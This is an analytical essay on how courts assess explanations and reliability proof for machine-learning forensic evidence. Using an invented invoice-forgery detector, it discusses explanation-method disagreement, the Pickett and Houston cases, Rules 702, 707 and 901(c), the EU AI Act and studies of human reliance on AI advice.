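The claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can run the model seems too strong, because an explanation can be a good guide to what to test even when it is poor evidence by itself. If an expert makes the what-if statement that the detector would have cleared the invoice had the bank account changed 42 days before it, anyone with access to the detector can check it. The rule about approval limits and new accounts likewise showed counsel which genuine invoices to look for. This is little help to a party that can't run the detector, so Bordt and colleagues' practical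 advice still holds.

*ExpProof* (2025) offers a technical answer for owners who want to keep their model confidential. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which keeps it secret and prevents anyone from swapping it later. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the owner calculated the explanation correctly by a method fixed in advance, without revealing the model. This would prevent the owner from inventing an explanation, but somebody still has to choose the method and the model. The protection would be stronger if both sides agreed on the method before anyone ran it.

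### Checking explanations from the outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations can check that the two match. They treat an explanation as a region of similar items together with a simple rule that should reproduce the model's answers there. The explanation's local loss is the share of items in the region for which the rule's answer differs from the model's. In the invented example, 120 invoices fit the rule about approval limits and bank accounts, and the detector flags 114 of them. The rule "flag everything that fits" is therefore wrong for 6 of the 120, a local loss of 5 per cent.

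The auditor can measure this only by seeing enough items from the region. If invoices arrive at random and 1.2 per cent fit the rule, the auditor needs about 4,200 invoices to see 50 that fit. If a more elaborate rule fits one invoice in 100,000, the auditor needs five million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller, and that with many inputs the regions are often far too small. So suppliers who pooled their flags and explanations could not establish whether the explanations were honest.

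The proof doesn't cover SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region where they apply. It also assumes that the auditor can't choose the items. If counsel are allowed to submit invoices to the detector, they can create as many as they like that fit the rule, but artificial invoices bring back the problem of impossible combinations.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions can't exist for arbitrarily complex models, even if the provider is honest and the software calculates everything perfectly. Presenting an explanation of such a model's decision more clearly would not add the missing information.

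Experts may also fail to notice the conflict of interest. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations of a bank's automated decisions found them hard to understand and lacking information the law requires. They generally thought customers could not use the explanations to exercise their rights. Yet they raised no concern that the bank's interests might conflict with its customers'. The researchers had provisionally concluded this from a questionnaire before they wrote the interview script, so they may not have questioned the experts closely about it.

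### When two methods disagree

One way to check an explanation is to explain the same flag with a second method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

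The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

On data about criminal defendants, with seven features and k = 5, this measure overstates how well the methods agree. Any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three, so agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The order of the features is more revealing. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

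The results varied greatly with the data. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). But when the features were single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001.

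Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 people who worked with or studied these methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. An expert witness who couldn't justify the choice of method would therefore not be unusual.

More recent studies find that explanations can differ even when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP gives different factor scores for different kinds of model whose predictions agree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that repeated runs of SHAP on the same case can disagree, even when the model is highly confident in its prediction.

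Some conclusions are more reliable than others, though. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how 120 explanations change when exact numerical inputs are replaced with bands such as "low", "medium" and "high". With three bands, SHAP typically moved about 5 per cent of the total credit between features, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed. With five or more bands, LIME's scores changed no more than they did when the researchers reran LIME. An expert's claim that the account change was the most important input may therefore be easier to defend than a claim that the tax code came fourth. Slight differences between two LIME charts may reflect only LIME's randomness.

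Disagreement between explanation methods can be useful to counsel. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes work that treats it as a sign of uncertainty or a reason to audit the model. Agreement is harder to interpret. LIME and SHAP both vary the inputs, so the same impossible invoices may mislead both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. If a developer has done this, agreement is weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

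### What to ask for

Most of these requests require someone to run the detector, but none requires its source code.

| Request | Result that should worry the court |
|---|---|
| Rerun the same version of the tool on the original file | The score or the explanation changes |
| Run it on genuine items that resemble the exhibit | It flags many of them for the same reason |
| Change the feature that the explanation names, then rerun | The score hardly moves |
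| Repeat the explanation with other reasonable settings and comparison groups | The main reason changes |
| Use a second explanation method of a different kind | It gives another main reason, or the opposite sign |
| Disclose the validation data | They contain few genuine items like the exhibit |
| Disclose every score and explanation the expert produced | The expert left out results that point elsewhere |

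Genuine invoices that resemble the disputed one are probably the most informative to test. In the invented example, the detector flags at least 90 per cent of genuine invoices that are just under the approval limit and follow a recent change of bank account. If counsel found 20 of these and had the expert run them through the detector, it would flag about 18. The expert would have to explain those flags too, probably with much the same chart as for the disputed invoice.

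The last request in the table concerns the 60 possible explanations. An expert should log every run and preferably write down the method, settings and comparison group before seeing any results. If a supplier's lawyer learns that the expert discarded 59 charts, the lawyer can ask what was in them.

Discrediting an explanation doesn't discredit the finding. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a challenge to a LIME or SHAP explanation is a challenge to an approximation of the model. Even if counsel proves that the factor scores are wrong, the flag still has a likelihood ratio of 45. To reduce the flag's weight, counsel has to show that the error rates behind that ratio don't apply to invoices like this one.

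### Adversarial testing

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal way to test evidentiary software in United States criminal trials, where the defence has a duty to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence. A tool that is right about 99 per cent of DNA mixtures may be wrong about all of the other 1 per cent, which may include the defendant's sample. Software that identifies people in video may work well by day and badly at night, and a gunshot detector that is accurate in a quiet street may fail among fireworks and traffic.

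They would therefore let the defence choose both the test cases and the standard the tool must meet. Let A be the tool and let Q be a type of test case, such as mixtures of two people's DNA with 100 to 200 picograms of material. The function check(A, Q) returns "pass" if the tool performs acceptably on Q. The defence selects a family F of such types, each matching some features of the case at hand. The tool passes the whole test only if

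check(A, Q) = pass for every Q in F.

The tool has to pass on the worst type of case as well as on average, so a good average can't hide a bad result. For example, the supplier's lawyer might set a maximum false-positive rate of 5 per cent for the disputed invoice, where the exhibit is a photographed printout sent through a messaging app.

| Test cases | Genuine invoices wrongly flagged | Result |
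|---|---|---|
| All invoices on file | 2% | Pass |
| Photographed printouts sent through the app | 9% | Fail |
| Just under the limit, with a recent change of bank account | at least 90% | Fail |

The detector fails, and the reasons are specific enough for a judge to discuss.

The proposal gives the opponent some of the freedom the expert had. Suppose a sound detector has a true false-positive rate of 2 per cent in every group, and counsel tests it on 20 separate groups of 50 genuine invoices. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one group will show a rate above 5 per cent by luck. Abebe and colleagues also want a tool to fail when a group is too small for a reliable measurement, which makes failure even more likely. They rely on the legal requirement of relevance to exclude unreasonable tests, and admit that their framework doesn't settle what happens when the prosecution objects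 to the defence's choices. Naming the groups before running the tests would help here too.

Opposing counsel's case for testing seems stronger than the case for relying on published validation studies. The head of the company that makes TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, co-authored seven of eight such studies of the program. He and two employees were thanked for their guidance in the eighth. The results may be correct, but the company's own researchers are unlikely to have searched hardest for the mixtures on which the program fails.

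### State v. Pickett

The best-known dispute about access also involved TrueAllele. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, and his lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, the developer, said full access would threaten its trade secrets. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), which supported disclosure in the case, the company offered an inspection at which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes and could not run the code.

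The developer's position was more reasonable than those terms suggest. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that Cybergenetics had let defence experts test the software in earlier cases and had supplied source code under protective orders, which limit who may see a document and how they may use it. It had claimed trade secrecy in more than ten cases, and the courts had sided with it every time. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the state's Attorney General also considered access to the code unnecessary.

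The trial court refused the defence's request, but an appeals court reversed it in February 2021. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote in the opinion, which Justia reproduces. They ordered disclosure under a protective order before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible. They reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information in the marketplace, not to keep relevant information from a defendant. They also cited a 2008 case in which New Jersey's highest court had ordered a breathalyser manufacturer to make disclosures. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled source code novel probabilistic genotyping* lists the penalties that could enforce the order, including suspension of a licence and criminal contempt.

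The judges called the earlier rulings in favor of secrecy a "house of cards" because later courts had repeated an observation from one case without examining it. A later filing in the state's Supreme Court, which Cybergenetics published, argued that this was an improper way to dismiss other courts' findings.

Abebe and colleagues note that reading a tool's source code can uncover programming mistakes, but that someone has to run the program to find its error rates. A neural network's code may be short and ordinary, while its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from training data. Access to an invoice detector's code without a working copy may therefore be of little use to opposing counsel.

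### The Houston teachers

A school district in Houston, Texas, used SAS software to rate its teachers. The software compared the growth in a class's test scores with the state average. The district divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and rated teachers who scored below −2 ineffective. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of exactly average teachers would score that low by chance. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

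The teachers received a list of the pupils linked to them, an overview of the method and instructions for reading their reports, but none of this let them recalculate a score. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that even the teachers' expert, with far more access to the code than any teacher had, could not reproduce the scores. The district didn't check the scores either. Correcting one teacher's data meant running the analysis again for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

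The judge compared this to a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. They could question the laboratory's director, but an appeals court held that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He dismissed their claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, a settlement then ended dismissals based on these scores.

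The district had argued that the teachers could not put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the district would then have to give up its policy. The New Jersey court ordered the developer to open its software, while the Texas court made the organisation that relied on the scores bear the consequences of secrecy. The Texas approach suits a company that has licensed its invoice detector from another firm and has no code to hand over. A judge could let the company choose between arranging proper tests and withdrawing the finding.

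Both rulings concerned the state's power over individuals, so a supplier in a private lawsuit can't simply rely on the same constitutional rights. A protective order can limit the risk that forgers will learn to evade the detector by allowing only the supplier's expert, and not the supplier, to examine it. The supplier then has to trust the expert it is paying, who can't fully discuss the evidence with it.

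### Parties without an expert

Abebe and colleagues point to a case involving TrueAllele in which the defence obtained more reasonable terms of access only after a coalition of skilled attorneys from across the country worked on it. Most defendants have no such help. The people who know a program best tend to work for its developer, whose main customers are police and prosecutors. Some developers also refuse research licences to independent academics while telling judges that their tools have passed peer review.

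Abebe and colleagues suggest that scientists write general sworn statements, which any defence lawyer could file, about the known weaknesses of common tools. They also want ready-made testing programs with databases of known cases, and public money for technical staff in public defenders' offices. The Legal Aid Society in New York already has a unit where technologists and lawyers work together. These measures would help most with tools that appear in thousands of cases. They would do less for a small supplier facing a detector that one company has trained on its own ledger, because nobody else has studied that detector.

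Even without its own expert, that supplier can ask how many explanations the company's expert produced, and how often the detector flagged genuine invoices from suppliers who had just changed banks. If the expert has never counted, the judge can take that into account without understanding the software. But the supplier may be unable to check any number the expert gives.

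## Must a court be given an explanation, or is proof that the method works enough?

If opposing counsel can't check an explanation, a court might do better to ask only for proof that the detector works. Some researchers want courts to insist on models that people can follow, while others hold that testing justifies belief in a result even if no one understands the model.

### The case for interpretable models

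Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, object to "black box" software in criminal investigations, meaning software that is too complex for people to understand or whose workings the owner conceals. Their examples are programs that interpret DNA mixtures, recognise faces and predict reoffending. They argue that supporters and critics of these programs both wrongly assume that black boxes produce more accurate evidence. They say research shows that "glass box" models, which are designed to be interpretable, can be more accurate, and that black boxes do predictably worse in settings like the criminal system. If they are right, a judge can exclude a black box without necessarily giving up better evidence.

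If a black box is no more accurate than an interpretable system, the state has little reason to use one against a defendant who may go to prison. Garrett and Rudin would therefore place a heavy burden on the government to justify any black box in a criminal case. They also call for rulings and laws that protect a right to interpretable forensic AI.

The claim about accuracy is well supported for tables of meaningful features, as with the rule lists that matched random forests at predicting reoffending, but less so for images and sound. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, write that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for calculating likelihood ratios. In the invented example, a court could reasonably demand an interpretable model for the ledger entry, but the same demand for the scanned image might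 leave it with only a human examiner's opinion.

The term "black box" also covers both secrecy and complexity, which have different remedies. A court can order disclosure of a secret method, but disclosure doesn't make a complicated network any easier to follow.

An interpretable model can also be inaccurate. Anyone can understand the rule about approval limits and recent changes of bank account, but half of the invoices that match it are genuine, and nobody could learn that from reading the rule.

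### The case for tested reliability

*The opacity myth* (Morrison, Basu and colleagues, 2022) replies to an interview study of 15 laboratory managers, prosecutors, defence attorneys, judges and academics. One interview question described machine-learning methods as often "black boxes" even to their developers. Morrison and colleagues, who develop forensic systems, call this a leading question with a false premise. They say they understand their methods, can describe the algorithms exactly, and can share the data and software. They argue that human judgement is the opaque method and that examiners seldom test it.

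They accept that jurors probably won't understand a machine-learning system, but courts call expert witnesses for that reason. They argue that the judge or jury instead needs to understand whether somebody has validated the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether the results show that it works well enough under those conditions.

Calling opacity a myth goes too far. A developer can know how a network learns and still not know what it has learned. The researchers who built the detector for AI-generated product photographs understood their method, but the detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats. But they discovered this by converting the files and retesting, so the example supports the remedy Morrison and colleagues recommend.

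Durán and colleagues accept that deep networks are opaque, in that nobody can say what a network's individual parameters represent or predict how its output would change if the input changed slightly. They argue that people can still be justified in believing the output, just as someone can sensibly take an umbrella because of a weather forecast without understanding meteorology. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is better justified if a reliable process produced it.

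In forensic work, the belief in question is the likelihood ratio. For the invented ledger detector, it would be the belief that a flag is 45 times more probable for an altered invoice than for a genuine one. An explanation would show how the system arrives at its output, whereas a justification only has to give good reasons for trusting the 45. Durán and colleagues describe three kinds of reason:

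- **Technical:** measured error rates, calibration, representative data and well-made software.
- **Scientific:** established knowledge which suggests that the task is possible. Faces and voices, for instance, do differ between people.
- **Social:** peer review, acceptance among specialists, agreed standards and certified practitioners.

Durán and colleagues' main example is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who claimed that an algorithm could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 90 per cent accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from law enforcement authorities and the others from the web, so the algorithm may have learned differences between the two sources. There is also no sound theory connecting a person's face with crime. Durán and colleagues point out that one could still "explain" a classification by highlighting the curve of the nose or the distance between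 the eyes. Neither that explanation nor the accuracy figure would make the classification more believable.

Proof that a method works therefore has to include more than an error rate. For an invoice detector, a court should also ask why a forged invoice would differ from a genuine one in the features the software checks. The answer is good if the detector looks for the compression traces that pasting a digit leaves, but weaker if it looks for unusual amounts, because honest suppliers also send unusual bills.

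Durán and colleagues expect judges and jurors to rely mostly on social reasons, since these are the easiest to check. That is risky because the developer's own staff took part in all eight validation studies of TrueAllele discussed earlier, and agreement among medical experts helped to convict Lucia de Berk. A detector that one company has trained on its own ledger may also have no peer-reviewed studies, standards or certified users. Durán and colleagues admit that there is no objective way to weigh the different reasons, and that when only a few are available, those may be given too much weight.

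### Average error and the individual exhibit

A court has to decide about a single case, but an error rate describes a whole group of cases. If the company in the invented example validates its detector on 1,000 genuine invoices picked at random, only about six will combine an amount just under the approval limit with a recent change of bank account. The detector wrongly flags at least 90 per cent of such invoices, but the overall rate of 2 per cent doesn't show this. With an explanation that named the amount and the bank account, the court would know which group to test.

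Morrison et al. and Durán et al. would both reply that a random sample was the wrong test. According to Durán et al., an expert validating a voice comparison should collect recordings of known speakers that match the case in features such as background noise, type of telephone and language, then form pairs from the same speaker and from different speakers. The expert uses some pairs to calibrate the likelihood ratio and keeps others back to check how well the system performs.

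This deals with the objection only if the expert knows which conditions matter. Durán and colleagues call the choice of data the most important subjective judgement that remains. If the expert overlooks a condition, it will be missing from both the calibration and validation data, so the test won't reveal the mistake.

An explanation can help to find a condition missing from the tests. If a saliency map suggests that the disputed scan's high score came from the fine stripes that appear in photographs of screens, counsel can ask whether the tests included such photographs. The map needn't be entirely faithful to be useful here, because a false lead results only in an extra test. But a map that shows nothing strange doesn't prove that the exhibit resembles the test cases, since traces of file compression may not be visible on the map. The expert should also compare the exhibit's resolution,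 format and history with those of the test files, which requires no explanation of the model.

The anomaly finding may still be right when the expert finds a mismatch, but the court doesn't know the error rate for such an exhibit until somebody measures it.

The false-positive rate becomes harder to measure as the group of comparable cases gets narrower, and eventually there are too few cases to learn much from. Suppose only 12 genuine invoices match the disputed one in every respect that seems relevant, and the detector flags none of them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 22 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

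An interpretable model has an advantage here. If a rule list flagged the invoice because the supplier's bank account changed 12 days earlier, and a letter from the bank shows that it changed 42 days earlier, anyone can see that the rule should not have applied. Validation can't reveal that the date used for one invoice was wrong. A court still needs an error rate for comparable cases, because checking the date doesn't show how often the rule flags honest suppliers.

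### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In United States federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

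In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court interpreted an earlier version of Rule 702 and made trial judges responsible for checking whether scientific testimony is reliable. The Court suggested several factors, including whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to technical and other specialised testimony, and a 2000 amendment added the main principles of these rulings to the rule.

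Morrison and colleagues correctly note that neither the rule nor these factors mention whether a person can follow a model's calculation. They report that the criminal practice directions for England and Wales also refer to validation but not to explainability. A judge may still find an explanation helpful when deciding whether a method is reliable.

The fourth requirement is that the method was reliably applied to the individual exhibit. A false-positive rate measured on clean scans is poor evidence of reliable application to a photographed printout. But courts don't always require error rates that match the exhibit. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, criticises United States v. Gissantaner (2021), in which an appeals court allowed DNA results from the program STRmix without requiring separate error rates for mixtures of different complexity or with different numbers of contributors.

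Where the rules of evidence don't apply, a court may accept even less. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a score from the secret COMPAS formula at sentencing. According to Afroze, the court did so because the score had not decided the sentence, the defendant had received it with a general description of the tool, and he could have challenged it through an expert. But a defendant can't learn from a general description how the tool reached his score or how often it is wrong about people like him.

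### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 concerns witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting a computer's output without an expert, for example through a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but may know nothing about how it works. In May 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. Under this rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

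The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, approved the proposed rule for publication in June 2025, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The rule has never been in force, though a law firm's article on Mondaq treats the June vote as final and calls the rule "newly adopted".

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of trial lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule as narrowly as the committee intended. AAJ (2026) also noted that the draft's examples of exempt "simple scientific instruments" included a mercury thermometer, which isn't a machine-generated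 source. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a 13-page letter in which the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". The law professor Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would fit an anomaly finding well.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then rewrote the rule. The new draft covers artificial intelligence instead of all machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires "an expert to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though the judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

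The committee's explanatory note to the draft comes closest to answering whether proof that a method works can replace an explanation. Under the note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies. An earlier version in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) was much the same, but did not require the party to make this showing "through an expert".

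A "low rate of error" would be too weak a test by itself. The invented detector wrongly flags only 2 per cent of genuine invoices, yet 69 per cent of its flags are false alarms. The note partly addresses this by telling judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether someone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. It also lists whether the process has been independently evaluated, whether there are records that let others reproduce the output, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

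Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might change little for the disputed invoice. If the company calls an expert to present the flag, Rule 702 already applies. Rule 707 would matter if the company submitted the detector's printout through an accounts clerk instead.

On 7 May 2026 the drafting committee decided not to publish the new draft until it had consulted technology experts. The National Law Review reports that the Standing Committee sent the rule back in June, but by then the drafting committee had already decided to hold it for further study.

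### Deepfakes and the draft of Rule 901(c)

The same committee has a working draft on deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. Under existing Rule 901, a party that offers a video or document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. For a video, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in it is usually enough.

Under draft Rule 901(c), an opponent who claims that someone fabricated an item with generative AI must first present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If the opponent succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the people in a video would no longer be enough, because a good fake would show the same faces.

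Neither step requires a party to explain a detector or prove its error rate, though a party that relies on a detector would probably have to offer some proof that it works. A Justice Department representative asked how an opponent could take the first step if the best fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, replied that there may be other signs, such as which device the item came from. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, thought the first step might be fairly easy, since a defendant could swear that he was not the person in the video.

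The draft would not cover invoices forged without generative AI. If somebody pasted a digit into the disputed scan with ordinary editing software, the usual rule would apply. Some committee members questioned this limit, because courts have long dealt with other forgeries and how a fake was made may not matter much.

The committee also disagreed about whether courts need the rule yet. At its request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied (about 45 per cent), 15 (1.6 per cent) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among those who had not, 82 per cent would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules.

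The survey is evidence that federal judges rarely hear these challenges, but fakes that nobody noticed would not appear in it. It also leaves out state courts, where Judge Furman expected problems to appear sooner, for example in family cases.

On 15 October 2026 the committee heard expert panels in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists on Rule 707 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that audio and video would become harder to authenticate, but the committee still appeared split. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judge Furman had said in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee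 published it that summer, so any new rule is now probably at least three years away.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, but doesn't govern which evidence a court may hear. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases and those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law.

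For high-risk systems, Afroze describes duties to manage risks (Article 9), examine the data for bias (Article 10), keep technical documentation (Article 11), log the system's operation automatically (Article 12) and let people override its output (Article 14). Article 13 adds that users must be able to interpret the output, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions. The Act therefore requires both intelligible output and evidence of performance, but not an interpretable model.

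Afroze argues that courts should presume evidence inadmissible if the technical documentation is missing, but the Act has no such rule. The documentation is mainly meant to let public authorities check compliance, so opposing counsel may still have to ask a judge for it.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

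Article 86 requires less than an explanation of the model. Suppose a prosecutor charges the supplier after a forgery detector flags the disputed invoice. The prosecutor might satisfy Article 86 by saying that the flag prompted an investigation, and that the charge is based on a mismatch between the invoice and the bank record. The supplier would not learn what triggered the flag or how often the detector flags genuine invoices. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation, and Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides that right. In a private lawsuit the supplier probably has no such right, because a company's own invoice detector is unlikely to be on the high-risk list.

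The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Afroze gives, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including law enforcement and justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When Article 86 will take practical effect is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

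The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, might require more. Durán and colleagues note that some scholars have asked whether its right to a fair trial requires explainable methods, and concede that such a requirement would defeat their argument.

### Guidance for judges in Canada and the US states

In 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, issued guidance on digital media evidence. According to Blakes, the guidance separates three categories: evidence where a party acknowledges using AI, evidence such as a witness statement that AI helped to write, and evidence where the use of AI is hidden or disputed.

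An expert's anomaly detector falls under acknowledged use, where the main question is whether the tool is reliable enough for its purpose. For a statement written with AI, the judge should ask whether the witness remains accountable for it. An expert who copies a language model's reasons into a report might fail that test. For disputed items, the council recommends asking where the evidence came from, who has handled it and what its metadata show, and it warns against relying on visual inspection alone. A judge can hold a separate hearing on whether to exclude the item, or admit it and give it less weight because of the doubts.

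Ontario may go further. Its Civil Rules Committee is preparing rules that would probably require parties to disclose AI-generated evidence. Evidence containing undisclosed AI-generated content would probably be presumed inadmissible.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards (short lists of questions for use during a hearing) for US state court judges, one on acknowledged AI evidence and one on unacknowledged AI evidence. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* describes questions about source, chain of custody (who has held the item since it was created), metadata and verification. It also suggests appointing a neutral expert in difficult cases, which could help a supplier who can't afford one.

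### What each text requires

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Explanation of the model | Proof of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and Daubert | In force | Not required, but may help | Required |
| Redrafted Rule 707 | Under study | Ordinarily required from an expert, though validation can make up for an inexplicable model | Required |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Under study | Not required | Concerns the item's authenticity, not a detector's error rate |
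| AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed | Users must be able to interpret the output | Required of suppliers, but not a condition for admitting evidence |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Practical start unclear | Covers the system's role in a decision, not its calculation | Not required |
| Canadian guidance | Advice to judges | Not among the main checks | Central where a party acknowledges using AI |
| US bench cards | Advice to judges | Not among the main topics | Questions about source and verification |

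Under Rule 702, a company that has tested its detector on invoices like the disputed one should be able to get the flag admitted even if nobody can explain the score. Getting it admitted should be much harder without such tests, however persuasive the company's chart of factor scores is.

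## Do explanations help people notice when the machine is wrong?

After a court admits an anomaly finding, someone has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have studied similar decisions outside court by giving volunteers and paid crowdworkers a machine's help with tasks involving reviews, apartment prices or mazes. These tasks have known answers, so the researchers can count how often people accept the machine's mistakes.

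### What an experiment has to measure

A good experiment has three groups. One decides without help, another gets the machine's advice, and a third gets the same advice with an explanation. If a study leaves out the group with advice alone, any benefit of the advice will look like a benefit of the explanation. The machine must also be wrong about some of the cases, so that the researchers can measure overreliance as the share of its wrong answers that people accept. (Underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject.)

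Overall accuracy can hide a large rise in overreliance. The acceptance rates in the first two rows of this table are invented:

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people accept | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice that people accept | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions, if the advice is right in 42 of 50 cases | 84% | 84% |
| Correct decisions on the invented detector's 288 flags | 63% | 47% |

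With the explanation, people accept 50% more mistakes. Their accuracy over the 50 cases stays the same because they also accept slightly more of the 42 correct answers. But the detector in the invented example is wrong about 198 of the 288 invoices it flags, so the same change would lower accuracy there by about 16 percentage points.

### Reviews and apartment prices

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. In earlier studies the machine was much more accurate than the people, so people who accepted more of its advice got more answers right. This study therefore used cases on which the machine was about as accurate as people working alone (84 per cent for the reviews and 65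 per cent for the logic questions).

Some participants worked alone, some saw the machine's answer with a confidence figure, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words highlighted by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for those given the answer and a confidence figure, and 88 per cent for those who also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any of the three tasks.

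On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people with explanations did 5 per cent better than the confidence group when the machine was wrong. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the machine's mistakes about books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. The finding the study is often remembered for, that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is right, applies to only two of its three tasks.

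The researchers also tried highlighting words that supported the opposite answer whenever the machine's confidence was low. People then agreed with the machine less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One difficulty is that the machine was still right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so someone who became more sceptical of all 25 would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

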